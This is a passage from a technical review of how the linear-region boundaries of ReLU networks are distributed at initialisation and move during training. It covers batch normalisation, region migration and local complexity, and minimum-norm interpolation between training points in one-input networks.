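When the input has two or more dimensions, boundaries are surfaces that extend to infinity, and their density falls more slowly. Özkan and Hirsch show that the density is proportional to 1/r at a large distance r from the origin. The case of two inputs can be checked by hand. From far away, a first-layer boundary is nearly a line through the origin. It adds a length of 2dr to a ring of radius r and width dr, whose area is 2πr dr, so each unit contributes a density of 1/(πr). The total amount of boundary in the plane is infinite, so there is no equivalent of the one-input result that 94% of breakpoints lie within 10 of the origin. In simulations with two, three and five inputs, the amount of boundary inside the unit ball was between 95% and 101% of the prediction.

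Even at initialisation, a network has fewer breakpoints per unit length far from the origin along a path straight out than along one that circles the origin at the same distance. A ray from the origin runs nearly parallel to the distant boundaries, and the density of breakpoints along it falls like 1/r², as with a single input. A circling path cuts across the boundaries, and the density along it falls only like 1/r.

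Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average distance from a random input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of units N. For 10,000 random points with the same pixel means and variances as MNIST, they measured average distances between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. These distances are consistent with boundaries passing close to a blank image, because the boundaries fan out from there and leave no large gaps at the distance of the images. Real training images gave similar results, so the boundaries were no more concentrated near images than near noise of the same scale.

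The formula of Özkan and Hirsch gives about nθ/π switches for a layer of n units along a segment between two inputs. Here θ is the angle between the endpoints, measured from a point at distance √(A/B) from the origin in an extra dimension perpendicular to the input space. When the biases are small compared with the data, θ is close to the ordinary angle between the two inputs. The segment's length affects the number of switches only by changing θ.

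Özkan and Hirsch tested the prediction on 569 breast tumours, each described by 30 standardised features, using untrained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Segments between two malignant tumours had 46.5 switches on average, compared with a predicted 47.1. Segments between a malignant and a benign tumour had 70.6, compared with a predicted 71.0.

The segments between classes crossed about 50% more boundaries, even though the networks had not been trained on any labels. Standardising the data puts the overall mean at the origin, so tumours of different classes tend to lie in different directions from the origin. The predicted counts correspond to average angles of roughly 100° between classes and 66° between malignant tumours. To tell whether training put extra boundaries between classes, the count in the trained network therefore has to be compared with the count on the same segments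 before training.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, a common component of deep networks, moves the boundaries to the data, whereas standardising moves the data to the boundaries. During training, a network processes examples in small groups called mini-batches. For a unit with weights w and layer inputs z, batch normalisation computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of w·z over the mini-batch and replaces the pre-activation with (w·z − μ)/σ. It then applies a learned scale and shift, which normally start at 1 and 0 and so have no effect at first. After training, the network uses fixed values of μ and σ based on the whole training set.

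With the shift at zero, the unit's boundary in the space of its layer's inputs is the hyperplane w·z = μ. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, prove that, for given weights, this choice of μ minimises the average squared distance between the hyperplane and the mini-batch. The distance from an input zᵢ to the hyperplane w·z = m is |w·zᵢ − m|/‖w‖, so the quantity to minimise over m is

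(1/N) Σᵢ (w·zᵢ − m)² / ‖w‖²,

where N is now the number of examples in the mini-batch. The derivative with respect to m is zero only when m is the mean of the w·zᵢ, which is μ. The smallest possible value is σ²/‖w‖². For a single input with w = 1 and examples at 4, 5 and 9, the breakpoint goes to 6 and the average squared distance is 14/3. With the breakpoint at 5 it would be 17/3.

Batch normalisation moves the region boundaries towards the data without using labels or training, even when the weights are random. If the input is an unstandardised calendar year, it puts every first-layer breakpoint at the mean year.

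Batch normalisation can concentrate boundaries around the data as a whole without concentrating them around individual examples. Balestriero and Baraniuk also prove that all the hyperplanes of a layer pass through the mean of that layer's inputs, since averaging w·zᵢ gives the same result as applying w to the average. Batch normalisation sets each hyperplane's position but not its orientation, and the point they share need not be near any example. In the earlier example of twelve points on a circle, every first-layer boundary passes through the centre, which is at distance 1 from every training point. These lines minimise the average squared distance to the training points, which is 1/2 for a line through the centre and 1/2 + h² for a line that misses it by h. But the boundaries are densest at the centre, where there are no training points.

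A hyperplane in a later hidden layer corresponds to a bent hyperplane in the input space. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove in a second theorem that moving the hyperplane closer to an example's hidden representation also moves the bent hyperplane closer to the example itself. The reasoning works when the hyperplane's old and new positions are on the same side of the representation, since any path from the example to the farther boundary must then cross the nearer one. The theorem does not imply that batch normalisation minimises the average squared distance in the input space for every layer.

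Balestriero and Baraniuk also measured where the boundaries lie in deep networks with random weights. One experiment used 50 points from a star shape in the plane and a network with 11 layers of 1,024 units. With random biases the boundaries spread out over the plane, and with zero biases they formed a rough bundle through the origin. They followed the data only with batch normalisation. In a second experiment, Balestriero and Baraniuk counted the boundary pieces of a convolutional network called ResNet9 near 100 CIFAR training images and near 100 random images with the same mean and variance. Batch normalisation increased the density around the real images but not around the random ones. This is a stronger form of concentration than the density formula gives, because the formula assigns the same density to all inputs at the same distance from the origin.

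### Density along a data manifold

The densities so far describe boundaries in the full input space. Tiwari and Konidaris (2023), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, extend Hanin and Rolnick's theorems to region density within an m-dimensional data manifold. They divide the (m − 1)-dimensional volume of the boundaries inside the manifold by its m-dimensional volume. On average, this density is at most

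2 × C_grad × C_bias × C_M × (number of units),

where C_grad bounds the gradients of the pre-activations, C_bias is the peak of the bias density and C_M depends on the manifold. As an input moves along the manifold, a pre-activation changes only through the part of its gradient that is tangent to the surface, and C_M is meant to capture how much of the gradient remains after projection onto the tangent space.

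Under the bound, the number of boundaries on the manifold is on the same scale as the number of units, even when the surrounding space has many more dimensions. Tiwari and Konidaris tested this with a circle in spaces of increasing dimension, using networks with 26 hidden units. Before training, the circle crossed about 26 regions, and this number did not grow with the dimension of the space. Circles and tractrices (curves with a sharp point) both began with about one region per unit, though the tractrix had more.

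Tiwari and Konidaris attribute the difference between the curves to a larger C_M for the tractrix, but their definition does not support this. They define C_M through the matrix norm of the projection, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. An orthogonal projection leaves tangent vectors unchanged and never lengthens a vector, so this norm is 1 for every manifold. The curves can still differ in how much the projection shortens gradients on average and in their position relative to the origin, but C_M measures neither.

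The theorem also gives only an upper bound. Tiwari and Konidaris leave a lower bound open, so their result does not imply that a random network has more boundaries on the data manifold than off it. They found a lower density of boundaries along curves of generated face portraits than along straight lines between the same images, but they had trained that network on random labels.

### From initial density to the trained network

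All these results describe averages over random networks, and an individual network can differ. Özkan and Hirsch do not prove how closely counts in individual networks follow their formula. Hanin and Rolnick found that even within a single network, distances to the nearest boundary varied over many orders of magnitude, because very small regions exist alongside large ones.

Output weights do not appear in the density formula either, because they change slopes without moving breakpoints, as in the three-breakpoint example. Labels affect the network only through training, which adjusts the output weights and can also move the boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick's formula still holds after training if the distribution of the trained weights satisfies its assumptions, but using it then requires the distribution of trained slopes and biases, which the initialisation does not provide. Boundaries can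 also move while the total number of regions stays about the same. On MNIST the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units throughout training, whereas in the breast-tumour networks training removed boundaries within classes and added them between classes.

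## How training moves region boundaries relative to the data

Training a classifier usually makes region boundaries sparser at the training examples than in the space between classes, though often only late in training. In networks without batch normalisation, the density of boundaries near an example tends to fall at first, rise while the network fits the training set, and fall again long afterwards. Experiments that stop at different stages therefore give different results on whether regions concentrate near the data. They also measure density over very different distances, from less than a thousandth of a unit around one image to the whole gap between two examples.

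### Training points compared with the space between them

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, counted how often hidden units switch along closed curves through the input space of MNIST classifiers. They averaged the results over 128 trained networks, each with 20 layers of 200 units. Some curves were ellipses through three training images of different digits, and others passed through three images of the same digit. For comparison, they also drew random ellipses around the origin, which almost certainly pass near no digit.

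Switches were less frequent near the three training images than between them, and less frequent on the same-digit ellipses than on the mixed ones. The rate was uniform along the random ellipses. If the three images are A, B and C, the point halfway between B and C on the ellipse is (2B + 2C − A)/3, which shows two digits superimposed with a faint negative of the third. The ellipses therefore leave the data manifold between the training images, especially when the digits differ.

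These networks had no biases, so multiplying an input by a positive number multiplied every pre-activation by the same number. No unit therefore switched on or off along a ray from the origin. The curves show how boundaries are spread over directions, but not whether they are denser at the data's distance from the origin than at smaller or larger distances.

The difference between same-digit and mixed ellipses may partly exist before training. Images of the same digit tend to lie in similar directions, and even a random network has fewer switches between inputs in similar directions. The dips at the training images are harder to explain this way. If the three images have equal norms and are equally far apart, the ellipse is a circle at a constant distance from the origin, and an untrained network without biases has the same expected switching rate all the way round. Novak and colleagues also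 drew the last hidden layer's boundaries in a plane through three training images for another network, before and after training. After training, the three images lay in areas with fewer boundaries.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the width of regions in MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. They defined a region's width as the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it. They compared regions that contain test images with regions on the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. They found each boundary point by moving in a straight line from a test image towards the average image of another class until the prediction changed.

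Regions on the decision boundary were usually narrower than regions around test images, but not everywhere. Zhang and Wu also moved from test images towards adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the prediction. The regions where the prediction changed on these paths were closer in width to those around the test images. A decision boundary can therefore pass close to an image without region boundaries being densely packed around that part of the decision boundary.

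### Early training: a fall and then a rise

In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick tracked networks trained on MNIST over 20 epochs (passes through the training set) and found that their linear regions changed only modestly. The number of regions along lines through the origin and a training image fell slightly at first and then recovered. The average distance to the nearest boundary rose quickly and then declined more slowly. The distribution of these distances changed little in the network they examined, apart from a slight shift towards larger regions.

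These results do not rule out that the boundaries moved, because breakpoints can move along a line while their number stays the same. Distances to the nearest boundary are more informative, and they were similar for training images, test images and random points. However, the random points were noise of about the same size as the digits, not distant inputs, and Hanin and Rolnick did not measure distances from points on the decision boundary.

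Hanin and Rolnick speculated that regions expand while a network learns general patterns and contract when it begins to memorise individual examples. Experiments on artificial data fit part of this idea. Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, trained networks on points with random labels, which a network can only memorise. With 500 points, which the network managed to memorise, the number of regions fell by about 15% in the first ten epochs and then rose well above its initial value. With 10,000 points, the network could not fit the labels and lost most of its regions, as in the similar experiment described earlier.

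Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, trained small networks to distinguish 0s from 4s in MNIST images reduced to 6 × 6 pixels. They bounded the number of linear regions that meet a ball of radius 0.4 around an individual input. Their algorithm computes, layer by layer, how far each pre-activation could move from its value at the centre of the ball. If the pre-activations of C units could change sign, the ball meets at most 2^C regions.

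This bound fell during the first several epochs and then rose. It also tended to be higher around training images than around random ones, which appears to contradict Novak and colleagues. This result should be treated with caution, partly because an upper bound can be far above the true number of regions. Zhu and colleagues also drew the random images' pixel values uniformly from a range of brightness, whereas much of a digit image is dark, so the random images probably had larger norms. Boundaries are sparser far from the origin even before training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of being near a training image from that of being near the origin.

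### Late training: boundaries move towards the decision boundary

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, continued training for much longer. They measured local complexity, which in their paper is the number of hidden units that switch within a small neighbourhood of an input. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose P random directions v₁, …, v_P at right angles to one another, and form the 2P points x ± rv_p around the input x.
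2. Pass all these points through the network.
3. Count the hidden units whose pre-activation is positive at some of the points and negative at others.

Most of their experiments used P = 25 and r = 0.005, but the neighbourhood is smaller than r suggests. The method counts a first-layer boundary at distance δ from x, with unit normal n, only if δ is less than r times the largest |n·v_p|. For a random direction in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, |n·v_p| is typically about 1/28, and the largest of 25 such values is about 0.08. The method therefore finds boundaries only within roughly 0.0004 of the image.

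The calculation is approximate in later layers because earlier layers distort the neighbourhood. Humayun and colleagues found little distortion in a CIFAR-10 network for r up to 0.014. They also compared their measure with exact region counts around 500 MNIST images at 20 stages of training, and the two followed similar trends.

Local complexity around the data went through three phases:

- In the first descent, it fell from its initial value. This phase depended on the initial weights and did not occur when Humayun and colleagues made them eight times larger than usual.
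- In the ascent, it rose, generally until the network fitted the training set.
- In the second descent, it fell again around both training and test examples.

The ascent is the stage when boundaries concentrate near the data, but the pattern differed between networks. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, local complexity rose sharply around the training images and much less around test images, so the boundaries concentrated around individual training examples. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, local complexity rose equally around both, so the boundaries concentrated around the data as a whole.

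Humayun and colleagues trained a four-layer network of width 200 on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. The second descent began after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 epochs. Around the same time, the network began to classify adversarial examples correctly, long after it had learned to classify ordinary test images. They call this delayed robustness and treat it as a form of grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training set.

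Local complexity also fell around random images in the second descent, so the boundaries had not moved from the data to arbitrary places. To locate the boundaries, Humayun and colleagues computed every one in planes through three training images. As training continued, the boundaries gathered around the decision boundary and left large regions around the images. The authors call this region migration.

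They also counted regions late in the training of a network that had started with enlarged weights. Two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two squares of the same size away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. The average was about 3.2 times as high near the decision boundary. The total length of the region boundaries probably differs by less, because most regions in such a crowded plane come from boundaries crossing each other. For randomly oriented lines, the number of crossings grows with the square of the total length, so 3.2 times as many regions corresponds to about 1.8 times the boundary length.

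More training data with correct labels made the migration happen earlier, while more data with random labels delayed it by prolonging the ascent. Humayun and colleagues do not have a theory of why the migration occurs. They point out that a classifier's output has to change most sharply at the decision boundary, so it makes sense for region boundaries to gather there, but this does not explain why they do so only late in training.

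### The exception under batch normalisation

Humayun and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their main experiments because it places boundaries close to the data. When they added it after every convolution in a CIFAR-10 network, local complexity was higher and its first descent disappeared. Local complexity still fell late in training, but less strongly, and the network did not become robust to adversarial examples. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation, trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity around test images kept rising, with no sign of migration.

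Zhang and Wu's measurements agree with this. Their networks with batch normalisation had the narrowest regions, including around test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the regions on the decision boundary in particular. All their networks classified 97.5% to 98.3% of test images correctly, so networks with very different arrangements of regions can classify ordinary images about equally well.

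Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, so the sparse neighbourhoods that Humayun and colleagues found without it may not be typical of networks used in practice.

### Evidence from transformers

Humayun and colleagues measured local complexity in the fully connected layers of two transformers, the type of network used in current language models, and found a similar late movement. One transformer learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The other was a 12-layer GPT model that learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare.

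For the GPT model, they mapped local complexity on a plane through three training points in the space of token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside the model. After 197 steps, complexity was very high, especially close to the training points. After 372,759 steps, it was concentrated away from those points, most clearly in the deeper layers. Over the same period, the model became more robust to small adversarial changes in the embeddings.

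These transformers used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so they do not have exact linear regions. Their attention layers are not piecewise linear either. The method still counts sign changes in pre-activations, which is where GeLU bends most. The results are evidence that the places where units switch move in a similar way, but they do not establish that a transformer has larger regions where it is exactly affine.

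### A second definition of local complexity

In 2025, Patel and Montúfar proposed a definition that is easier to analyse. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each bias, then average region density over the data distribution. They shrink the neighbourhood to a point, whereas Humayun and colleagues count the switching units in a neighbourhood of fixed size.

Hanin and Rolnick's density formula applies here too, with the bias noise as the source of randomness. The local complexity is approximately

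Σ_i E[‖∇z_i(x)‖ ρ_i(z_i(x)) 1_i(x)],

where z_i(x) is the weighted sum in unit i without the bias, ρ_i is the probability density of the unit's threshold, and 1_i(x) is 1 if some path of active units connects unit i to the output and 0 otherwise.

In the three-breakpoint example, every gradient has length 1. With σ = 0.1, the density is about 4.0 at the breakpoint x = 1 and 0.04 at x = 0.3. Its average over data spread evenly between −1 and 3 is 0.75, the same as the ordinary density.

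Patel and Montúfar's measure can also change when no boundary moves. Suppose we multiply the second unit's incoming weight and bias by 0.01 and its outgoing weight by 100. The network still computes the same function, and the breakpoint stays at x = 1. But the same bias noise now shifts the breakpoint 100 times as far, so the unit's contribution at x = 1 falls from 4.0 to 0.04, and its contribution to the average falls from 0.25 to 0.04. The measure used by Humayun and colleagues would not change, because it depends only on signs. A fall in Patel and Montúfar's measure during training can therefore be due to smaller weights, boundary movement, or both.

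#### Low-rank features

Patel and Montúfar connect local complexity with the number of input directions that affect a layer. Let J_ℓ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients, at a given input, of the weighted sums in layer ℓ. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which a small change to the input affects the layer. The local rank is the average of this rank over the data.

The connection follows from the density formula, because each ρ_i is at most 1/(σ√(2π)) and the local complexity is therefore at most this constant times the sum of the gradient lengths. In a layer with n units, the sum of the row lengths of J_ℓ is at most √n times the square root of the sum of its squared entries. That square root is at most √rank times the largest factor by which J_ℓ can stretch a vector. If the stretching factor stays the same, a layer with a lower-rank J_ℓ, which responds to fewer directions,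 therefore has a smaller upper bound on its density of boundaries.

The paper's inequality uses the number of inputs in place of this argument's factor that depends on the layer's width, and it cannot hold in general. For example, a layer of 100 units with a single input has rank at most 1, but it can have 100 breakpoints among the data. Low rank limits the number of directions boundaries can face, but the number of boundaries also depends on the width.

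Patel and Montúfar tested the connection between local rank and local complexity on a network that learned a map between two Gaussian distributions. The two fell together late in training. On other datasets, local rank behaved in a more complicated way.

#### Slopes on the data

They also relate local complexity to total variation, which they define as the average length of the output's gradient over the data. The output depends on the input only through each hidden layer, so its gradient can be long only if some of that layer's weighted sums also have long gradients, or if the later layers amplify small changes. Long gradients in the hidden layers then imply many boundaries near the data, provided that the weighted sums are close enough to their thresholds. This gives an inequality of the form

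constant × total variation − corrections ≤ local complexity,

in which the constant is smaller when later layers can amplify changes more.

The conditions matter because an affine function can have any slope without any boundaries. In that case, every weighted sum is far from its threshold and the inequality is almost uninformative. When the conditions hold, a network with few boundaries near its training examples must also be fairly flat there, so a small change to an input has less effect on the output. When Patel and Montúfar trained a network on 1,000 MNIST images, local complexity and total variation both fell late in training while robustness to adversarial examples improved. They note that the relationship was less simple in other settings, because the amplification by later layers also changes during training.

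#### A possible cause of the late fall

Small weights limit the gradients in the density formula, so shrinking the weights can reduce local complexity. Patel and Montúfar suggest that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, contributes to the late fall in this way. In their experiments, networks with more weight decay usually had lower local complexity.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Humayun and colleagues used weight decay only in their fully connected MNIST experiments, and the second descent also occurred in their other networks. In some of their experiments, strong weight decay lowered the peak of the ascent but delayed or removed the second descent. Patel and Montúfar's limit also becomes useless as weight decay approaches zero, and they list a detailed analysis of how local complexity changes during training as an open problem.

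### Changes within and between classes

Özkan and Hirsch (2026) measured how training changes the number of switches on the same segments. They split the breast-tumour data described earlier into training and test sets in ten ways. For each split, they trained five networks for 300 steps, using the whole training set at each step. They compared the number of switches before and after training along segments between tumours in the test set. As a control, they used segments between random off-manifold points with the same scale as the data.

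| Endpoints of the segment | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers | First of three | Second of three | Third of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two malignant tumours | −24.1% | −27.3% | −7.7% | −27.1% | −48.5% |
| Two benign tumours | −22.5% | −25.9% | −7.6% | −26.1% | −45.1% |
| One of each | +18.6% | +15.5% | +7.6% | +10.1% | +30.5% |
| Two random points | −4.3% | −9.2% | 0.0% | −10.4% | −17.7% |

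The second and third columns give the change in the total number of switches for each architecture, and the last three give the change in each layer of the deeper network. Every hidden layer had 64 units. The changes within and between classes had the same direction in all 50 trained networks of each architecture.

In the two-layer network, the number of switches between tumours of different classes was about 1.5 times the number between two malignant tumours before training, and about 2.4 times after. In the deeper network, the change was largest in the last hidden layer. This fits the pictures by Humayun and colleagues, in which deeper layers contribute most to the cluster of boundaries around the decision boundary. Boundaries in later layers can bend, so they can follow the decision boundary more closely than the flat boundaries of the first layer.

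Most of this redistribution took place within 150 to 300 training steps, so it does not require the very long training after which local complexity fell in the MNIST experiments. But a count along a segment does not show where on the segment the switches occur. Boundaries could move from within a class to the space between classes while remaining dense close to some training examples.

The evidence comes from one dataset, and all ten splits reuse its 569 tumours. Özkan and Hirsch found the same directions of change with other widths, bias variances and training lengths, but tested these on only one split.

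### Boundaries that barely change the slope

Region density does not measure how much the slope changes between regions. For example, adding x to 0.001 times the tent function gives a network with the same breakpoints as the tent, at 0, 1 and 2. Its slopes are 1, 1.001, 0.999 and 1, so its graph is almost a straight line.

For this reason, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* that density is a fragile measure of nonlinearity. They compare it with absolute deviation, the area between the network's output along a segment and the straight line joining the output values at the two ends. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the absolute deviation is 1 for the tent and 0.001 for the nearly straight function.

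They trained two kinds of convolutional network, VGG8 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They then measured density and absolute deviation along 1,024 closed paths, each connecting eight slightly shifted copies of a training image. Across different training conditions, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 would mean that the paths had the same order on both.

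The two measures also responded differently to incorrect labels, which require a more irregular function. Replacing some or all of the labels with random ones increased the absolute deviation on at least 99% of the paths in both networks. Density rose on 78% to 100% of the paths in ResNet18, but on almost none in VGG8. When ResNet18 was trained at increasing widths with 20% incorrect labels, density rose steadily, while absolute deviation rose until the network was just wide enough to fit every training label and then fell. The widest networks had the most regions, but neighbouring regions had more similar affine functions.

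Gamba and colleagues also compared trained networks with the same networks before training. Density near the training images was higher after training on 79% to 100% of the paths, depending on the network and the labels. Humayun and colleagues, by contrast, found that density fell late in training. But the paths are much longer than the neighbourhoods in Humayun and colleagues' experiment, since shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change many pixel values substantially.

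Region boundaries near the decision boundary could in principle have little effect on the output, which limits what we can conclude from region migration. Humayun and colleagues' pictures provide some evidence against this, because they also show the steepest slopes near the decision boundary. Özkan and Hirsch checked that nearly every switch they counted changed the slope of the output, but they did not report the typical size of the change.

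### When boundaries concentrate near the data

The stage of training explains some of the disagreement. Hanin and Rolnick saw a fall and a recovery, which match the first descent and the ascent. They trained for 20 epochs on the 60,000 images of MNIST, so the network processed 1.2 million examples, counting repeats. In Humayun and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 images, the second descent began after about 2 million examples. Hanin and Rolnick may therefore have stopped too early to see it, although the comparison is rough because the speed of migration depends on the network and the size of the training set.

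Novak and colleagues and Özkan and Hirsch found a clear pattern without looking for a late phase of training, so timing does not explain their results. Both groups compared the data with the space between examples, whereas Hanin and Rolnick compared digits with noise and measured only the distance to the nearest boundary. A network can have a boundary very close to almost every input and still have many more boundaries between classes than within them.

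Where the boundaries move also depends on the task. Most of these experiments used classifiers, whose output can be nearly flat within a class but has to change between classes. In regression, the output may have to curve where the data are. Humayun and colleagues describe a network that learned a function of two inputs, equal to sin x₁ + cos x₂ for negative x₁ and to zero elsewhere. The network's boundaries were much denser on the curved side than on the flat side. Training therefore does not always move boundaries away from the examples. Boundaries tend to collect where the learned function has to bend, which in a classifier is mostly between the classes.

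The random segments in the breast-tumour experiment provide the most direct evidence about inputs away from the data. Training changed the total number of switches along these segments by only 4% in the two-layer network, and the first-layer count in the deeper network did not change on average. The trained networks therefore kept much of their initial density of region boundaries in directions unrelated to the classes. The segments' endpoints were about as far from the origin as the data, so the result applies to off-manifold inputs with similar norms, not to those with very large norms.

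## What the network does in the gaps between training points

Many networks can fit the same training data exactly but give different outputs between the training points. A network with more hidden units than examples has more breakpoints than it needs to fit the data, so it can oscillate in a gap without changing the training loss. Which of these functions the network learns depends on the training method, including the size of the initial weights, any penalty on large weights and the noise in the updates.

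In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) trained a network with 200 hidden units on five points, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with values 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. With small initial weights, the network usually learned the zigzag of straight lines joining the points. With larger initial weights, it followed a seemingly arbitrary curve between them.

When the network has a single input variable, theory can describe exactly what it does in the gaps between training points. The points are then ordered, and each gap is the interval between two neighbours.

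### The smallest weights that fit the data

A minimum-norm interpolant is a network that fits the training data exactly with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Ideally, training with very weak weight decay produces such a network. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all the functions these interpolants can represent when the network has one input and one hidden layer. The penalty in the paper covers the incoming and outgoing weights of the hidden units but not their biases, and the networks include an extra, unpenalized term ax + b.

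This penalty on weights amounts to a penalty on changes of slope. A unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v changes the network's slope by |wv| in absolute value at its breakpoint, and it adds (w² + v²)/2 to the penalty. Multiplying w and the bias by any positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so the weights can be rescaled until |w| = |v|, where the unit's penalty is smallest and equals |wv|. The smallest penalty for a given function is therefore the sum of the absolute slope changes at its breakpoints. Minimum-norm interpolants are the functions that fit the data with the smallest such sum.

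Let the training points be (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m) from left to right, and let

s_i = (y_{i+1} − y_i)/(x_{i+1} − x_i)

be the slope between neighbours. The discrete curvature at an interior point x_i is the sign of s_i − s_{i−1}. It is positive where the data turn upwards, negative where they turn downwards, and zero where three points lie on a line. Hanin proves that a piecewise linear function through the data is a minimum-norm interpolant exactly when it meets these conditions:

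- To the left of x₂ and to the right of x_{m−1}, it follows the straight line through the two outermost points on that side.
- It is straight between neighbours with opposite curvature, and on both sides of a point with zero curvature.
- Along a run of neighbours with positive curvature, its slope never decreases. In each gap it lies on or below the segment that joins the two points, and on or above the extensions of the segments in the two adjacent gaps. A run with negative curvature follows the same rule upside down.

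### An example with six points

For the training points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 5), the slopes between neighbours are 0, 1, 3, 1 and 0. The discrete curvature is therefore positive at x = 1 and x = 2 and negative at x = 3 and x = 4. If straight lines join the points, the slope changes by 1, 2, 2 and 1 in absolute value, for a total of 6. No function that fits the data has a smaller total absolute change in slope.

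The curvatures at x = 2 and x = 3 have opposite signs, so the function must be straight between them. Suppose it instead rose with slope 2 as far as x = 2.5 and with slope 4 from there to x = 3. It would still fit the data, but the sequence of slopes would be 0, 1, 2, 4, 1, 0, and the absolute changes in slope would add up to 8, compared with 6 for the straight line.

Between 1 and 2 the data turn upwards at both ends, and several functions have the same cost. At x = 1.5 the output can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The lowest option stays at 0 until x = 5/3 and then climbs with slope 3. The gap between 3 and 4 offers the same freedom upside down. Taking the extreme option in both gaps gives

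f(x) = 3 ReLU(x − 5/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 10/3),

which fits all six points with two breakpoints, neither of them at a training point. The straight-line version has four breakpoints, one at each interior training point, and both versions cost 6.

Every minimum-norm interpolant of these data equals 0 for all x < 1 and 5 for all x > 4. The line on each side depends on only two training points. If the last value were 5.1 instead of 5, the function would continue with slope 0.1 and reach 6.1 at x = 15.

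Minimum-norm interpolants are never steeper than the steepest straight line joining neighbouring training points, so they cannot oscillate wildly in a gap. Hanin uses this to show that if the true function never changes faster than a rate L, and m training points are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the error in that range is at most 2L/m. No method using only L and the training values could improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

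The theorem describes the best solutions but does not prove that training finds one. Hanin considers it plausible that gradient descent would find one if the weight decay shrinks to zero. He also cites earlier work in which adding random noise to the labels during training favoured the same set of functions. In the five-point example of Maennel and colleagues, the curvature alternates in sign, so the theorem allows only the zigzag. Training from small initial weights usually produced the zigzag, although that experiment had no weight penalty.

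### How a penalty on biases breaks the tie

Penalising the biases as well leaves only one minimum-norm interpolant. The cost is then

∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx,

as *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) explains. For a ReLU network, this means multiplying each slope change by √(1 + x²) at its breakpoint before adding them up. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023) proves that this extra factor makes the solution unique and favours functions with few breakpoints.

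In the six-point example, the straight-line version now has a penalty of 16.33, and the version with two breakpoints has the minimum penalty, 16.27. Merging two upward bends into one at their weighted average position lowers the penalty because the graph of √(1 + x²) curves upwards.

*Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies a penalty that favours few breakpoints more strongly. It raises each slope change to a power p between 0 and 1 and adds the results. With p = 1/2, the penalty is 4.83 for the first version and 3.46 for the second. The paper proves that, for small enough p, the solution has the fewest breakpoints possible and also minimises the ordinary sum of slope changes.

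### The kernel regime: breakpoints that hardly move

Whether gradient descent moves the breakpoints depends partly on the relative size of the weights in the two layers. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, write each hidden unit's contribution as c ReLU(ax − b), which has its breakpoint at b/a. The gradient with respect to a and b contains the factor c. The larger a and b are, the more they have to change to move the breakpoint a given distance. For given training errors and a given position, the breakpoint's speed is therefore proportional to |c|/√(a² + b²).

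Williams and colleagues prove that gradient descent with very small steps keeps c² − a² − b² constant for every unit, so an imbalance between the layers persists during training. If the incoming weights start much larger than the outgoing ones, the breakpoints hardly move and training mostly adjusts the outgoing weights.

In the kernel regime, the prediction at x is a weighted sum of the values K(x, x_j), where the kernel K is a fixed measure of similarity between x and each training input x_j. Very wide networks can enter this regime because each unit needs to change only slightly to fit the data. When all the weights are trained and change only slightly, K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

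If the breakpoints are fixed and the outgoing weights start near zero, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared outgoing weights. This sum is smaller when many units share a bend. If every incoming weight is 1, a single unit that changes the slope by 1 needs an outgoing weight of 1, which adds 1 to the sum. A hundred units with nearby breakpoints can make the same change with weights of 0.01, which together add only 0.01. Hanin's penalty would be 1 in both cases. The network in the kernel regime therefore spreads its bends over many breakpoints, and its graph looks smooth.

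For infinitely many units, Williams and colleagues prove that this fit minimises

∫ |f″(x)|²/ν(x) dx,

where ν(x) is larger where more units have their initial breakpoints. If the biases come from a uniform distribution over an interval, the result is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that join at the training points. Gaussian weights and biases give a different smooth curve, because their breakpoints are denser near the origin. In an experiment with ten points from a square wave, Williams and colleagues trained only the outgoing weights, and the network approached a cubic spline as its width grew.

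The table compares three fits to the six-point data. The spline has zero curvature at the two outermost points.

| x | Straight lines | Two breakpoints | Cubic spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| 3.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.77 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 5.03 |

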